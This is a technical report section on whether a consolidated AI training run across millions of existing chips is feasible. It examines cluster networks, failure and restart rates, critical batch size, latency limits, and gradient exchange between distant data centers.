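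Google connects many of its chips directly to one another. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a training pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Google also uses optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fiber to another without reading the data. They can't route individual packets as an ordinary switch does, but operators can use them to change which groups of chips are connected. NAND Research lists the switches among the features meant to keep the TPU 8t productive despite faults.

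### The largest documented clusters

| Cluster | Chips | Network | Measured utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, training test reported in 2026 | 98,304 H100s in four buildings | Three tiers per building, 2.8:1 oversubscription between zones and buildings | 45% |
| OpenAI, pretraining run reported in 2026 | About 75,000, probably GB200s | Two tiers, multiple planes | Not published |
| Google, TPU 8t design announced in 2026 | Up to 134,000 | Two tiers, multiple planes, joining many pods | Not published |

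xAI's Colossus sites have more computing power, but xAI hasn't published comparable measurements. Google also says its software can train on more than a million TPUs in one cluster, which is a claim about capability and not a report of a completed run.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta test. The chips sustained about 450 trillion FLOP/s each, or 45% of the H100's 16-bit peak. This is the best evidence that a cluster spread over several buildings can train efficiently, though the test was short and the figure leaves out time lost to breakdowns. For comparison, ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips with its older MegaScale system.

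At Meta's site, messages between racks in the same zone took 7 times as long as messages within a rack, and messages between buildings took 30 times as long. Meta therefore put each copy of the model on 8,192 chips in one building, so only gradients had to cross between buildings.

### Sites built for inference

An inference site needs fast links only among the chips that hold one copy of a model, so it can have smaller groups of connected chips, less bandwidth between groups, or no scale-out network at all. Google's TPU 8i, designed mainly for inference, comes in pods of up to 1,152 chips, about an eighth the size of the company's training pods.

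No one has published a count of how many of the 16 million H100e in the reference case have a training network. Some sites that serve users do have one, including Colossus 1, which xAI built for training. The usable share could be anything from a minority to most of the stock, and this uncertainty matters at least as much as the uncertainty about how many chips are installed.

Even on a weak network, the gradient exchange would take only a small part of each training step. For a model of 3 trillion parameters split over 8,192 chips, roughly as in Meta's test, each copy of the model receives about 12 terabytes per step, or 1.5 GB per chip. At 400 Gb/s per chip with 2.8:1 oversubscription, this takes less than a tenth of a second. If the eight chips of a server share a single 100 Gb/s connection, it takes about one second, compared with 20 seconds for each of Meta's steps.

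The harder problem is traffic within each copy of the model. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB of chip memory, while the model's parameters take up 6 terabytes at two bytes each. A copy needs at least ten servers for the parameters alone, and many more for the gradients and other data used in training. These servers have to exchange data throughout each training step. A site without a scale-out network would suit only much smaller models, or separate work such as generating rollouts.

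### What a retrofit takes

Retrofitting a site for training means adding the missing switches, optical transceivers and cables, and sometimes new network adapters in the servers. An inference site with recent Nvidia racks may already have the adapters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* counts 72 external ports of 400 Gb/s on a GB200 rack, so such a site might need only the equipment outside the rack.

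Connecting 131,072 H100s at 400 Gb/s each through four planes of 512-port switches would take 3,072 switches and about 262,000 cables, with a transceiver at each end. At Epoch AI's price of $20,000 per switch and the $1,000 per transceiver that Gherghescu and colleagues assumed, the equipment would cost about $590 million, or $4,500 per chip. The per-chip cost is 16% of the 2024 price of an H100 and excludes adapters, installation and lost working time. For a million chips, the equipment would cost $4.5 billion, not far below the $5.6 billion it would cost to rent the chips for 100 days at March 2026 prices.

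The older ConnectX-7 adapters in most H100 servers may not work well with this design. Araujo and colleagues list ConnectX-8, but not ConnectX-7, among the adapters that support their method of spreading traffic over planes. An organizer would have to replace the adapters, change the communication software or accept a network with more tiers.

Meta has given the only rough timing for a conversion on this scale. It emptied five production data centers and built a cluster of 129,000 H100s in them in "a matter of months" (Meta, 2025). Workers moved thousands of racks and rebuilt the networks between the buildings, according to VAST Data, a storage company. Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering for infrastructure, said it was "extremely expensive to take down data centers that are in production" (Oladimeji, 2025, *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*).

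A consolidated project could avoid much of that work by leaving most racks where they are. But Meta was converting its own nearly identical buildings, while an organizer would face many layouts and owners. If rewiring took three months, it would last about as long as the 100-day run itself. A site that already has a training network is therefore worth much more to the organizer than one with the same number of chips but no such network.

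### How often a large cluster breaks down

If chips fail independently, doubling the number of chips in a cluster doubles the failure rate and halves the expected time between interruptions. That time equals the chip-hours per interruption divided by the number of chips.

The best-known record of interruptions comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, and Meta still spent more than 90% of the time training. In newer data, Salpekar and colleagues found 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 chips, but they estimate a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips.

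| Basis | Chip-hours per interruption | Interval at 100,000 chips | Interval at 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 51,000 | 30 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Meta's newer 32,000-chip job | 83,000 | 50 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips | 30,000 | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The last two rows differ by almost a factor of three, so simple scaling from smaller clusters may be too optimistic. A power fault or software bug can stop many servers at once. The estimates count chips, not H100e. A million H100e of Blackwell hardware would be only about 400,000 chips, so it would break down less often than a million H100s if each chip were as reliable as an H100.

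A gathered fleet would probably start out less reliable than Meta's. Meta says it and its partners cut the normalized interruption rate about 50-fold, but this took sustained work on hardware Meta knew well.

Network faults are now easier to survive than chip faults. In a 50,000-chip OpenAI run, a faulty transceiver repeatedly cut four links. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered, without anyone restarting the job. During a 75,000-chip run, operators rebooted a failed upper-tier switch with no effect on throughput, because the traffic had already moved to other paths.

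### Checkpoints, spares and fault-tolerant training

In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops the whole run. Engineers replace its server with a spare, reload the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters and other training state) and repeat the steps done since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but they take time to save. *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that the storage network is often slower than the training network, which makes frequent saving harder.

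Providing enough spare chips is a minor problem. At Meta's highest failure rate, a million chips would have 800 failures a day. If each failure kept an eight-chip server out of use for a day, the run would need 6,400 spare chips, less than 1% of the total.

Restarting takes longer as clusters grow. In Meta's tests, connecting the chips took 17 seconds at 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds at 98,000. Even with spares ready, a full restart took up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. At one million chips, the next failure would usually come before the restart finished.

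Meta's fault-tolerant method treats each copy of the model as a separate unit. When a chip fails, the other copies drop the affected one and continue. The affected copy reloads its parameters from other chips while those chips keep training, then rejoins by contributing a gradient of zero for the step it missed. In trials with small models on 256 chips, dropping and restoring copies did not significantly affect the models' final quality.

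Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with 12 copies, each 18-minute cycle would have 8 minutes of full training, 7 minutes of training with 11 copies, and 3 minutes in which everything stops. Effective training time would be 80%, and utilization over the whole run would be 36% instead of 45%. The 3-minute figure depends on two fixes working. In the test, the failure stopped the other copies for about 3 minutes, and they stopped for roughly another 100 seconds when the failed copy returned.

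The same method would be too slow for a million chips. The run would have about 122 copies of 8,192 chips each. Even at Meta's highest failure rate, each copy would fail only once every 3.7 hours, so less than 5% of the copies would be missing at any time. But every failure would stop all the copies for 3 minutes, and failures would come every 1.8 to 5 minutes, so the run would lose at least 60% of its time. To keep the loss to 10%, each stoppage could last only 11 to 30 seconds, and a single training step in Meta's test took about 20 seconds.

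Some faulty chips produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from such silent data corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 training. At the same rate, a million chips would have nearly seven a day. In its newer job, Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. One fault corrupted 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. Meta now looks for such servers by running the same training calculation more than once and comparing the results. An organizer could test borrowed machines this way before the run, but some faults appear only under the load of a full training job.

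## How batch size and latency limit the number of chips

Even with a fast network and few breakdowns, a million chips are useful only if each training step contains enough work for all of them. Steps have to run one after another, so extra chips can only hold more copies of the model, which makes each batch larger, or divide the work of each copy more finely. Both approaches eventually stop helping, because enlarging an already very large batch hardly improves the step, and very small pieces of work leave chips waiting for data.

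### Why larger batches stop helping

A batch is a sample of the training data, so its gradient is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of that estimate by B. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes the step much more useful. Once the batch is so large that the estimate is nearly exact, doubling it again doubles the computation per step but barely improves the step.

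McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed this trade-off as a formula. Let S be the number of steps and E the number of examples that a run needs to reach a given level of performance. Smin is the fewest steps that would do, with enormous batches, and Emin is the fewest examples, with tiny ones. Then

**(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1**

The critical batch size, Bcrit, is Emin/Smin, the minimum number of training examples divided by the minimum number of steps. Since the number of examples, E, is the batch size, B, times the number of steps, S, the formula gives S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B) and E = Emin × (1 + B/Bcrit). When B equals Bcrit, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

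| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose an organizer starts at the critical batch size, then uses ten times as many chips to process a batch ten times as large in the same time per step. The run finishes 45% sooner but uses 5.5 times as much compute to reach the same result. Even at the critical batch size, as defined here, a run needs twice as many tokens as a small-batch run to reach the same result. The formula for training compute doesn't account for this inefficiency.

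McCandlish and colleagues tested the relation on eight tasks, and it fit most of them well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for one small image model to at least 10 million observations for the video game Dota 2, and it typically grew tenfold or more during training. They expected it to be larger for reinforcement learning on complex tasks, where outcomes vary more from one attempt to the next. A run that spends much of its compute on reinforcement learning might therefore be able to use larger batches, although games are limited evidence for language models.

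Their only language experiment used a small network of an older type. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the size of each parameter's update separately. Later measurements are better evidence about modern language models.

### How the critical batch size grows with data

Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many models to the same target loss, a measure of prediction error, at different batch sizes. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives their fit as

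**critical batch size = 17.75 × D^0.47**

with both the batch and the training data, D, in tokens. Bergsma and colleagues (2025) also found growth with roughly the square root of D, according to Epoch AI. On either account, a run with four times the data can use a batch about twice as large, but it also needs about twice as many steps. Both groups found that the critical batch size depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model, so an organizer can't raise it much just by training a larger model on the same data.

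Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, used a method that needs less compute and also tracks the critical batch size during training. They took saved checkpoints of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, open models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training from each for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. For both models, it started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

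The test may have been too short to show that 17 million tokens is a permanent ceiling on batch size. At that size, 2 billion tokens last only about 120 steps, which gives the optimizer little time to recover from the change. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test could give larger values, and they say it is unclear whether their curve fits the square-root law. A permanent ceiling of 17 million tokens would severely limit a consolidated run.

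They then trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens in three ways and finished each run with 50 billion more. The first run used a batch of 1,024 documents throughout. The second started at that size and doubled its batch twice as the critical batch size rose. It took 43% fewer steps than the first and reached a slightly lower final loss. The third used 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens, throughout. It took 75% fewer steps than the first, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher. The first run did best on a set of question-answering tasks, but the differences were small. This suggests that even a small model can train with a 17-million-token batch with little loss in quality.

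Work from 2026 hasn't settled the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best loss changed by at most 0.004, so the researchers judged every batch to be below the critical size. Zhang and colleagues' fit gives a critical batch size of only 0.9 million tokens for that much data. The two experiments used different training methods and criteria for the critical size, which could easily account for a factor of two.

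*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a scaling law that treats model size, number of steps and batch size as separate quantities. The law matches earlier findings on the critical batch size, and researchers can fit it with far fewer training runs. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final performance. An organizer with too many chips would care more about the critical size, because it might accept somewhat worse performance per token to finish on time.

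### Extrapolating to 2,000 trillion tokens

Epoch AI considered a run that trains a model with 4 trillion active parameters on 2,000 trillion (2e15) tokens. It would take 4.8e28 FLOP, slightly more than the reference case's 4.1e28 FLOP. The table shows what the measurements imply if the run has to finish in 100 days.

| Basis | Tokens per batch | Steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues, extrapolated by Epoch AI | 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
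| Zhang and colleagues' fit | 0.28 billion | 7.2 million | 1.2 seconds |
| Merrill and colleagues' plateau, if it never rose | 17 million | 119 million | 0.07 seconds |

The first two rows differ by a factor of four even though both rest on roughly a square-root law. Both also extrapolate very far. The run would use about 67 times the roughly 30 trillion tokens of Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, and over 3,000 times the data in the OLMo experiment. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens is about 15 times the 75 million used for A.X K1. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the exponent. If the exponent were 0.40 instead of 0.47 beyond 600 billion tokens, the batch in the second row would be 43% smaller.

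The organizer could make the steps longer by training a larger model on less data. The "Chinchilla" rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of training compute, whereas this example uses 500. At 20, the same compute would train a model of 20 trillion parameters on 400 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' fit then gives a batch of 130 million tokens and steps of 2.8 seconds, more than twice as long as before. But a model with five times as many active parameters would cost much more to run afterwards.

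### How the work per chip shrinks

A.X K1's training run used about 49,000 tokens per chip in each step. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens split across 16 million H100e would come to only 69 tokens per H100e, and a batch of 0.28 billion would come to 17. Thousands of chips work together on each copy of the model, so no chip would process 69 tokens alone, but each would have far less work to do between exchanges of data than in an ordinary run.

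Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how this affects utilization. Their simplified neural network consists only of large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in a real language model. They assume a three-month run with 20 tokens per parameter, on eight-chip servers connected by InfiniBand. Their simpler formulas use a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers. They also assume that chips never fail and that tokens spread evenly among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which probably makes their results optimistic.

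Under the 20-token rule, a model with twice the parameters also needs twice the data, so it takes four times the compute and, in a fixed time, four times as many chips. But if the batch size stays the same, each step involves only twice as much arithmetic, so each chip does half as much work per step. Increasing the batch size with the size of the run reduces this problem, but removes it only if the batch grows quickly enough.

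Smaller pieces of work are less efficient because arithmetic shrinks faster than data movement. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows and columns takes about 2d³ FLOP but only about 3d² reads and writes of numbers, so halving d cuts the arithmetic eightfold and the data movement only fourfold. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Unless the matrices have at least about 900 rows and columns, the chip has to wait for its memory. The links between chips are slower still, so they can require even larger pieces.

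Pipeline parallelism divides the batch further, into microbatches. To remove nearly all the idle time, engineers need about twice as many microbatches as groups of layers. If each of 100 layers has its own group of servers, a 4-million-token batch must be split into 200 microbatches of 20,000 tokens, each divided among all copies of the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that an H100 server needs about 590 tokens from each microbatch to avoid waiting on memory. The run could then keep only about 34 copies busy, however many servers the organizer had.

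Chips beyond that point still add some speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the constraint, utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the number of chips would then make the run 59% to 68% faster. An organizer with plenty of chips might therefore accept low utilization, especially if the chips cost it little.

### The minimum step time

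Latency, the delay before a calculation or message starts, sets a firmer limit because adding chips doesn't shorten it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100 with standard software, however small the matrices. Sending results between chips also takes microseconds. They use a combined figure of 9 microseconds for the multiplication and the transfer.

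Their network has two matrix multiplications per layer in the forward pass, and at least two more must follow one another in the backward pass. The minimum time for a step is therefore

**4 × number of layers × latency = 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds**

At that speed, a three-month run could fit about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, it would process 8.8e15 tokens, enough for a model of about 440 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training that model would take about 2e31 FLOP, which is the absolute barrier in the paper's analysis.

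Latency inside a site wouldn't stop the reference run, which has 2,000 trillion tokens. Each step would take 1.2 seconds under Zhang and colleagues' fit, about 330 times the minimum step time, and 0.07 seconds under the OLMo plateau, 20 times the minimum. The chips might still be inefficient for other reasons.

Reaching the 3.6-millisecond minimum also requires a schedule that leaves many chips idle. An efficient pipeline schedule takes about three times as long per step. The numbers of parameters and tokens must then each fall by a factor of three, so the largest run that latency allows at good utilization is nine times smaller, or about 3e30 FLOP.

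### The limits for a three-month run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph then used a fuller simulation to search for the best way to divide each run. They count utilization as falling once it is below 80% of what a single chip can sustain on its own. The sparse models in the table are mixture-of-experts models.

| Hardware | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers on InfiniBand | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
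| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1e29 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4e29 FLOP | 7e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips, with a tenth of the latency | 5e31 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |

Utilization begins to fall at about 1e28 FLOP with ordinary networks. Faster interconnects could move that point to about 1e30 FLOP, and no run can exceed about 1e31 FLOP in three months without lower latency, larger batches or shallower models.

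The batch-size assumption matters more than the hardware. In the main simulation, the batch grows with the sixth root of training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived this rate from the idea that the critical batch size rises as a model's remaining error falls, because it takes more examples to detect what is still wrong with a better model. They and Epoch AI also tried faster batch growth.

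| How the batch grows | Increase for 100 times the compute | Where utilization begins to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth root of compute | 2.2 times | 2e28 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues' fit, at 20 tokens per parameter | 3.0 times | 3e30 FLOP |
| A law fitted by the Chinese developer DeepSeek | 4.5 times | 3e33 FLOP |

A modest difference in growth rate thus moves the limit by five orders of magnitude. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its test models on more data than the 20-token rule recommends. Even for a given growth rate, they say their simpler estimates are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude. These estimates are too uncertain to treat 2e28 FLOP as a hard ceiling on a consolidated run, or to assume that the run could go far past it efficiently.

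In the simpler formulas, the limits on a run's total compute rise with the squares of the batch size and training time, and fall with the square of the number of layers. A nine-month run could therefore use nine times as much compute as a three-month run before reaching the same bottleneck, although the same chips would supply only three times as much. An organizer with enough time could make these limits much less restrictive by using fewer chips for longer.

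### What has changed since 2024

Developers have made the most progress on batch size. The simpler formulas use a batch of 4 million tokens, as developers did for GPT-3 and Falcon-180B. DeepSeek-V3's batch reached 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI, and A.X K1's reached 75 million. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main simulation allows larger batches for sparse models. But for a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, their rule allows a 63-million-token batch only when training compute reaches about 6e26 FLOP, which is more than Grok 4 used. The rule was therefore probably too cautious. However, these examples don't show how much training efficiency the developers gave up by using such large batches, and nobody has published a run with a batch near a billion tokens.

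Sparse models have become common, but sparsity alone doesn't raise the limit on the number of chips, because each expert processes only some of the tokens and its matrix multiplications are therefore smaller. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that sparsity helps only if it lets the batch grow by more than a factor of the square root of the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, which has a ratio of 18, the batch would have to be more than 4.2 times that of a comparable dense model. The large batches of recent sparse models are encouraging, but they don't show how much sparsity contributed.

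Nvidia has extended its fastest links from 8 chips to 72, which partly achieves the "NVLink speed between all chips" case. But its chips' computing speed has grown faster than their link bandwidth, so a GB300 has about a fifth less bandwidth per unit of computing speed than an H100. According to Epoch AI, the same problem had already given the H100 a lower limit than the older A100. A consolidated fleet would also include many older eight-chip servers.

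There is less reason to expect latency to fall. Epoch AI found in 2024 that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. A tenfold reduction would bring the delay between chips to only a few times the delay of reading a chip's own memory, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that engineers could reduce it much further with anything like current technology.

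Wider models with fewer layers would help with both bandwidth and latency, because they have larger matrices to divide among chips and fewer operations that must run in sequence. In the models behind the Chinchilla law, depth grew as roughly the 0.27 power of parameter count, but the researchers didn't test whether that was the best choice. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how much performance a shallower model would lose. An organizer could test this on small models before the run, but would have to assume that the result held for a model hundreds of times larger.

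## Connecting distant sites for step-by-step synchronization

No known site holds more than about 5% of the world's AI compute, so a consolidated run would have to divide each batch among sites that may be thousands of kilometers apart. The simplest way to do this is data parallelism, in which each site holds at least one complete copy of the model and the sites exchange gradients at every step.

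NVIDIA reduces long-distance traffic with a hierarchical all-reduce. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, leaving each chip with one part of the site's total. They exchange those parts with chips at the other sites, then share the results locally. Each site therefore has to send out only one set of gradients, however many copies of the model it trains. The heavier traffic from tensor and expert parallelism stays inside each site.

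The chips can also send gradients while they compute. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so that layer's gradient can travel while the chips work on earlier layers.

### Distance and bandwidth

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber. The sender also needs time to put all its data on the line, which depends on the bandwidth. Ignoring small delays in the equipment,

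**exchange time = 5 microseconds × kilometers + bits sent ÷ bits per second**

More fiber shortens the second part but not the first, though the first is usually small. In an early estimate, Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop connecting major US data centers. Light would take 55 milliseconds to go around it, so an exchange that needed two circuits would take 110 milliseconds. A 100-day run would have time for 79 million of these exchanges, but the 2,000-trillion-token run in the previous section needs only 1.8 million steps if its batches can reach 1.1 billion tokens.

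Smaller models may be more sensitive to distance. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulates models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on up to 8,192 chips, divided between two data centers up to 1,000 km apart. According to the paper, even tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce utilization. Steps are probably much shorter for models of that size, so the same delay takes up a larger share of each one. The paper also simulates hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air instead of glass and arrives about a third sooner. Over 4,800 km, that would save 8 milliseconds per exchange.

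### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI worked out how one run could span 23 new data centers in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The sites would be connected in a ring by 4,800 km of fiber. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 51,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, equal to roughly 9 million H100e. With 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization, they could complete the 2,000-trillion-token run from the previous section in 100 days.

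The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add no more than about 5%, or a quarter of a second, to each 4.8-second step.

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (1.15e15 bits). The sites divide it into 23 parts and pass these around the ring in both directions, each adding its own values, until every site has the full total. Each link carries about 1.15 petabits each way, which takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second (Pbps). Light needs another 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km, and the switches add less than 1 millisecond. The total is about 220 milliseconds, so the run would take less than five extra days even if the chips did nothing during the exchanges.

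Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million. One pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gb/s, so a 6 Pbps link needs about 120 pairs. Per kilometer, burying the cable costs about $53,000 and the materials another $6,700, for a total of $290 million. The other $120 million pays for about 240 switches at each site.

This estimate is probably too low, because Epoch AI's list of costs has no entry for transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. The 23 links would need about 345,000 of them. At $1,000 each, the price used earlier for links inside a site, they would add $345 million, and long-distance transceivers cost more. But even if the network cost several times Epoch AI's estimate, it would be cheap compared with the data centers and racks, which cost about $240 billion.

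Epoch AI's more important assumption for consolidation is that the sites and fiber are purpose-built. Every site has the same racks, and the fiber carries only this run's traffic. An organizer of existing chips would have to work with whatever machines and cables were already there. Epoch AI also assumes that engineers have already solved how to coordinate the chips within each site.

The result also depends on batch size. If steps lasted 1.2 seconds, as the less optimistic square-root fit in the previous section implies, the same exchange could add 18% to each step instead of 5%. If useful batches stopped growing at 17 million tokens, steps would last 0.07 seconds and each exchange would take three times as long as the computation.

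### The same exchange over existing links

The 11.2 million H100e in the United States at the end of 2025 would fill about 24 campuses the size of Amazon's in New Carlisle. Epoch AI's design has nearly the same number of sites, but the links between existing campuses may be much slower. The table shows how long sending a 16-bit gradient would take at different link speeds, not counting the delay from distance.

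| Link capacity | Fiber pairs needed | 72 trillion parameters | 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s, an ordinary business internet connection | Part of one | 32 hours | 53 minutes |
| 3.2 Tbps, one increment of Google's private cloud links | Part of one | 6 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 51.2 Tbps | 1 | 23 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 200 Tbps, the whole MAREA transatlantic cable | 4 | 5.8 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
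| 1 Pbps | 20 | 1.2 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 6 Pbps, Epoch AI's design | 118 | 0.19 seconds | 0.005 seconds |

At 200 Tbps, exchanging the large model's gradient takes longer than the 4.8-second step. The chips would be idle 55% of the time if they couldn't compute during the exchange, or 17% if computation and exchange overlapped perfectly. One 200 Tbps link would slow the whole ring, even if all the others ran at 6 Pbps.

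A model with 2 trillion parameters would fit easily, but it is too small for this much compute. If it used one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token, as Epoch AI's model does, the reference case's 4.1e28 FLOP could train it on about 60,000 trillion tokens, three times the top of Epoch AI's range for all the data available by 2030.

A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, might be a better compromise. Computation per token depends on how many parameters the token uses, but each exchange has to include all the model's parameters. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would need about as much computation per token as Epoch AI's model but send only one-eighteenth as much data. An exchange at 200 Tbps would take 0.32 seconds. However, dense models generally learn less from the same amount of compute.

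Some companies already have links much faster than 200 Tbps. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps between pairs of data center regions, well above the 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's design, but doesn't state the distances. Within each region, though, Meta typically oversubscribes the connection between the training networks and this long-distance layer by about 4.5 to 1.

Fairwater is Microsoft's family of very large AI data centers. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, said in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* that neighboring Fairwater sites near Atlanta would share a "one petabit network". Microsoft hasn't published the bandwidth of the longer connection to its Wisconsin sites.

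These connections are within one company. An organizer that wanted to train on Amazon's, Meta's and Microsoft's chips together would also need fast links between companies, but the existing ones seem to be slower. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes a service that connects Google's cloud to other clouds and customers' sites in increments of 3.2 Tbps. The service can reach petabit speeds, but a customer would need more than 300 increments for 1 Pbps.

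### Finding fiber and adding more

Network owners rarely publish how much unused fiber they have on a given route. The best indication comes from Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, which reports that the company has dedicated 120,000 miles of fiber to its AI network. Some of it is new, and some Microsoft acquired years ago and repurposed, so at least one large owner had fiber to spare. Microsoft doesn't explain how it counts the miles, though. Epoch AI's ring would need about six times as much fiber if Microsoft counts each fiber in a cable separately, but if it counts miles of cable, it has enough to go around the ring 40 times.

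Google has more than 10 million km of fiber on land and under the sea, according to Koley and Singh, but its long-distance traffic grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025. An organizer could take over some of that capacity by displacing other traffic, much as it would displace other work from the chips.

Putting unused fiber into service requires transceivers, amplifiers and switches, but no digging. Connecting 24 sites in a ring at 200 Tbps would take about 12,000 transceivers. A 6 Pbps ring of the same size would take 360,000, which would probably be much harder to obtain quickly.

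New routes would take longer. Crews would have to lay 48 km of cable a day to complete 4,800 km in 100 days, and Epoch AI expects permits for interstate construction to be complicated. Even to join five neighboring data centers into one cluster, Meta dug new fiber trenches and quadrupled the network capacity, according to Converge Digest. An organizer in a hurry would therefore have to choose sites partly for the fiber that already connects them.

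### Multi-site training so far

Google has the most experience with synchronous training across data centers. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, describes training the largest, Gemini Ultra, this way. Each group of several thousand TPUs split the model among its chips, and the groups exchanged gradients between data centers. Google later trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPUs in multiple data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2 to 20 pods and suspects that they were in two to four nearby buildings. If so, Google's runs are good evidence that synchronous training works across nearby buildings, but only weak evidence that it works across regions.

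*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5's training, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Goodput is the rate of useful training progress after subtracting losses such as time spent recovering from failures. It doesn't measure how long the chips waited for gradients during normal operation.

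NVIDIA has published a clearer test of distance. It first trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then split the job equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Training across the two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilization fell only from 51% to 49%.

The round trip between the two cities took 21 milliseconds, about twice the delay expected from 1,000 km of fiber, so the cable probably took an indirect route or the equipment added delay. If Epoch AI's ring had the same problem, each exchange would take about 24 milliseconds longer, which would hardly matter. The test is less informative about bandwidth because its model was about 200 times smaller than Epoch AI's and NVIDIA didn't give the link's capacity.

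In late 2025, Microsoft connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also reaches older AI supercomputers, which makes it the closest commercial example of a consolidated fleet. But Microsoft also intends to use the network to run separate jobs at separate sites, and it hasn't published the efficiency of a single run across both regions. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said at the launch that nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet because nobody had reached the necessary scale.

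Google says it can run a cluster of a million TPUs across several sites, and that the same kind of network could connect up to 960,000 Nvidia chips (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*). Google did not give the distances between sites or a measured efficiency.

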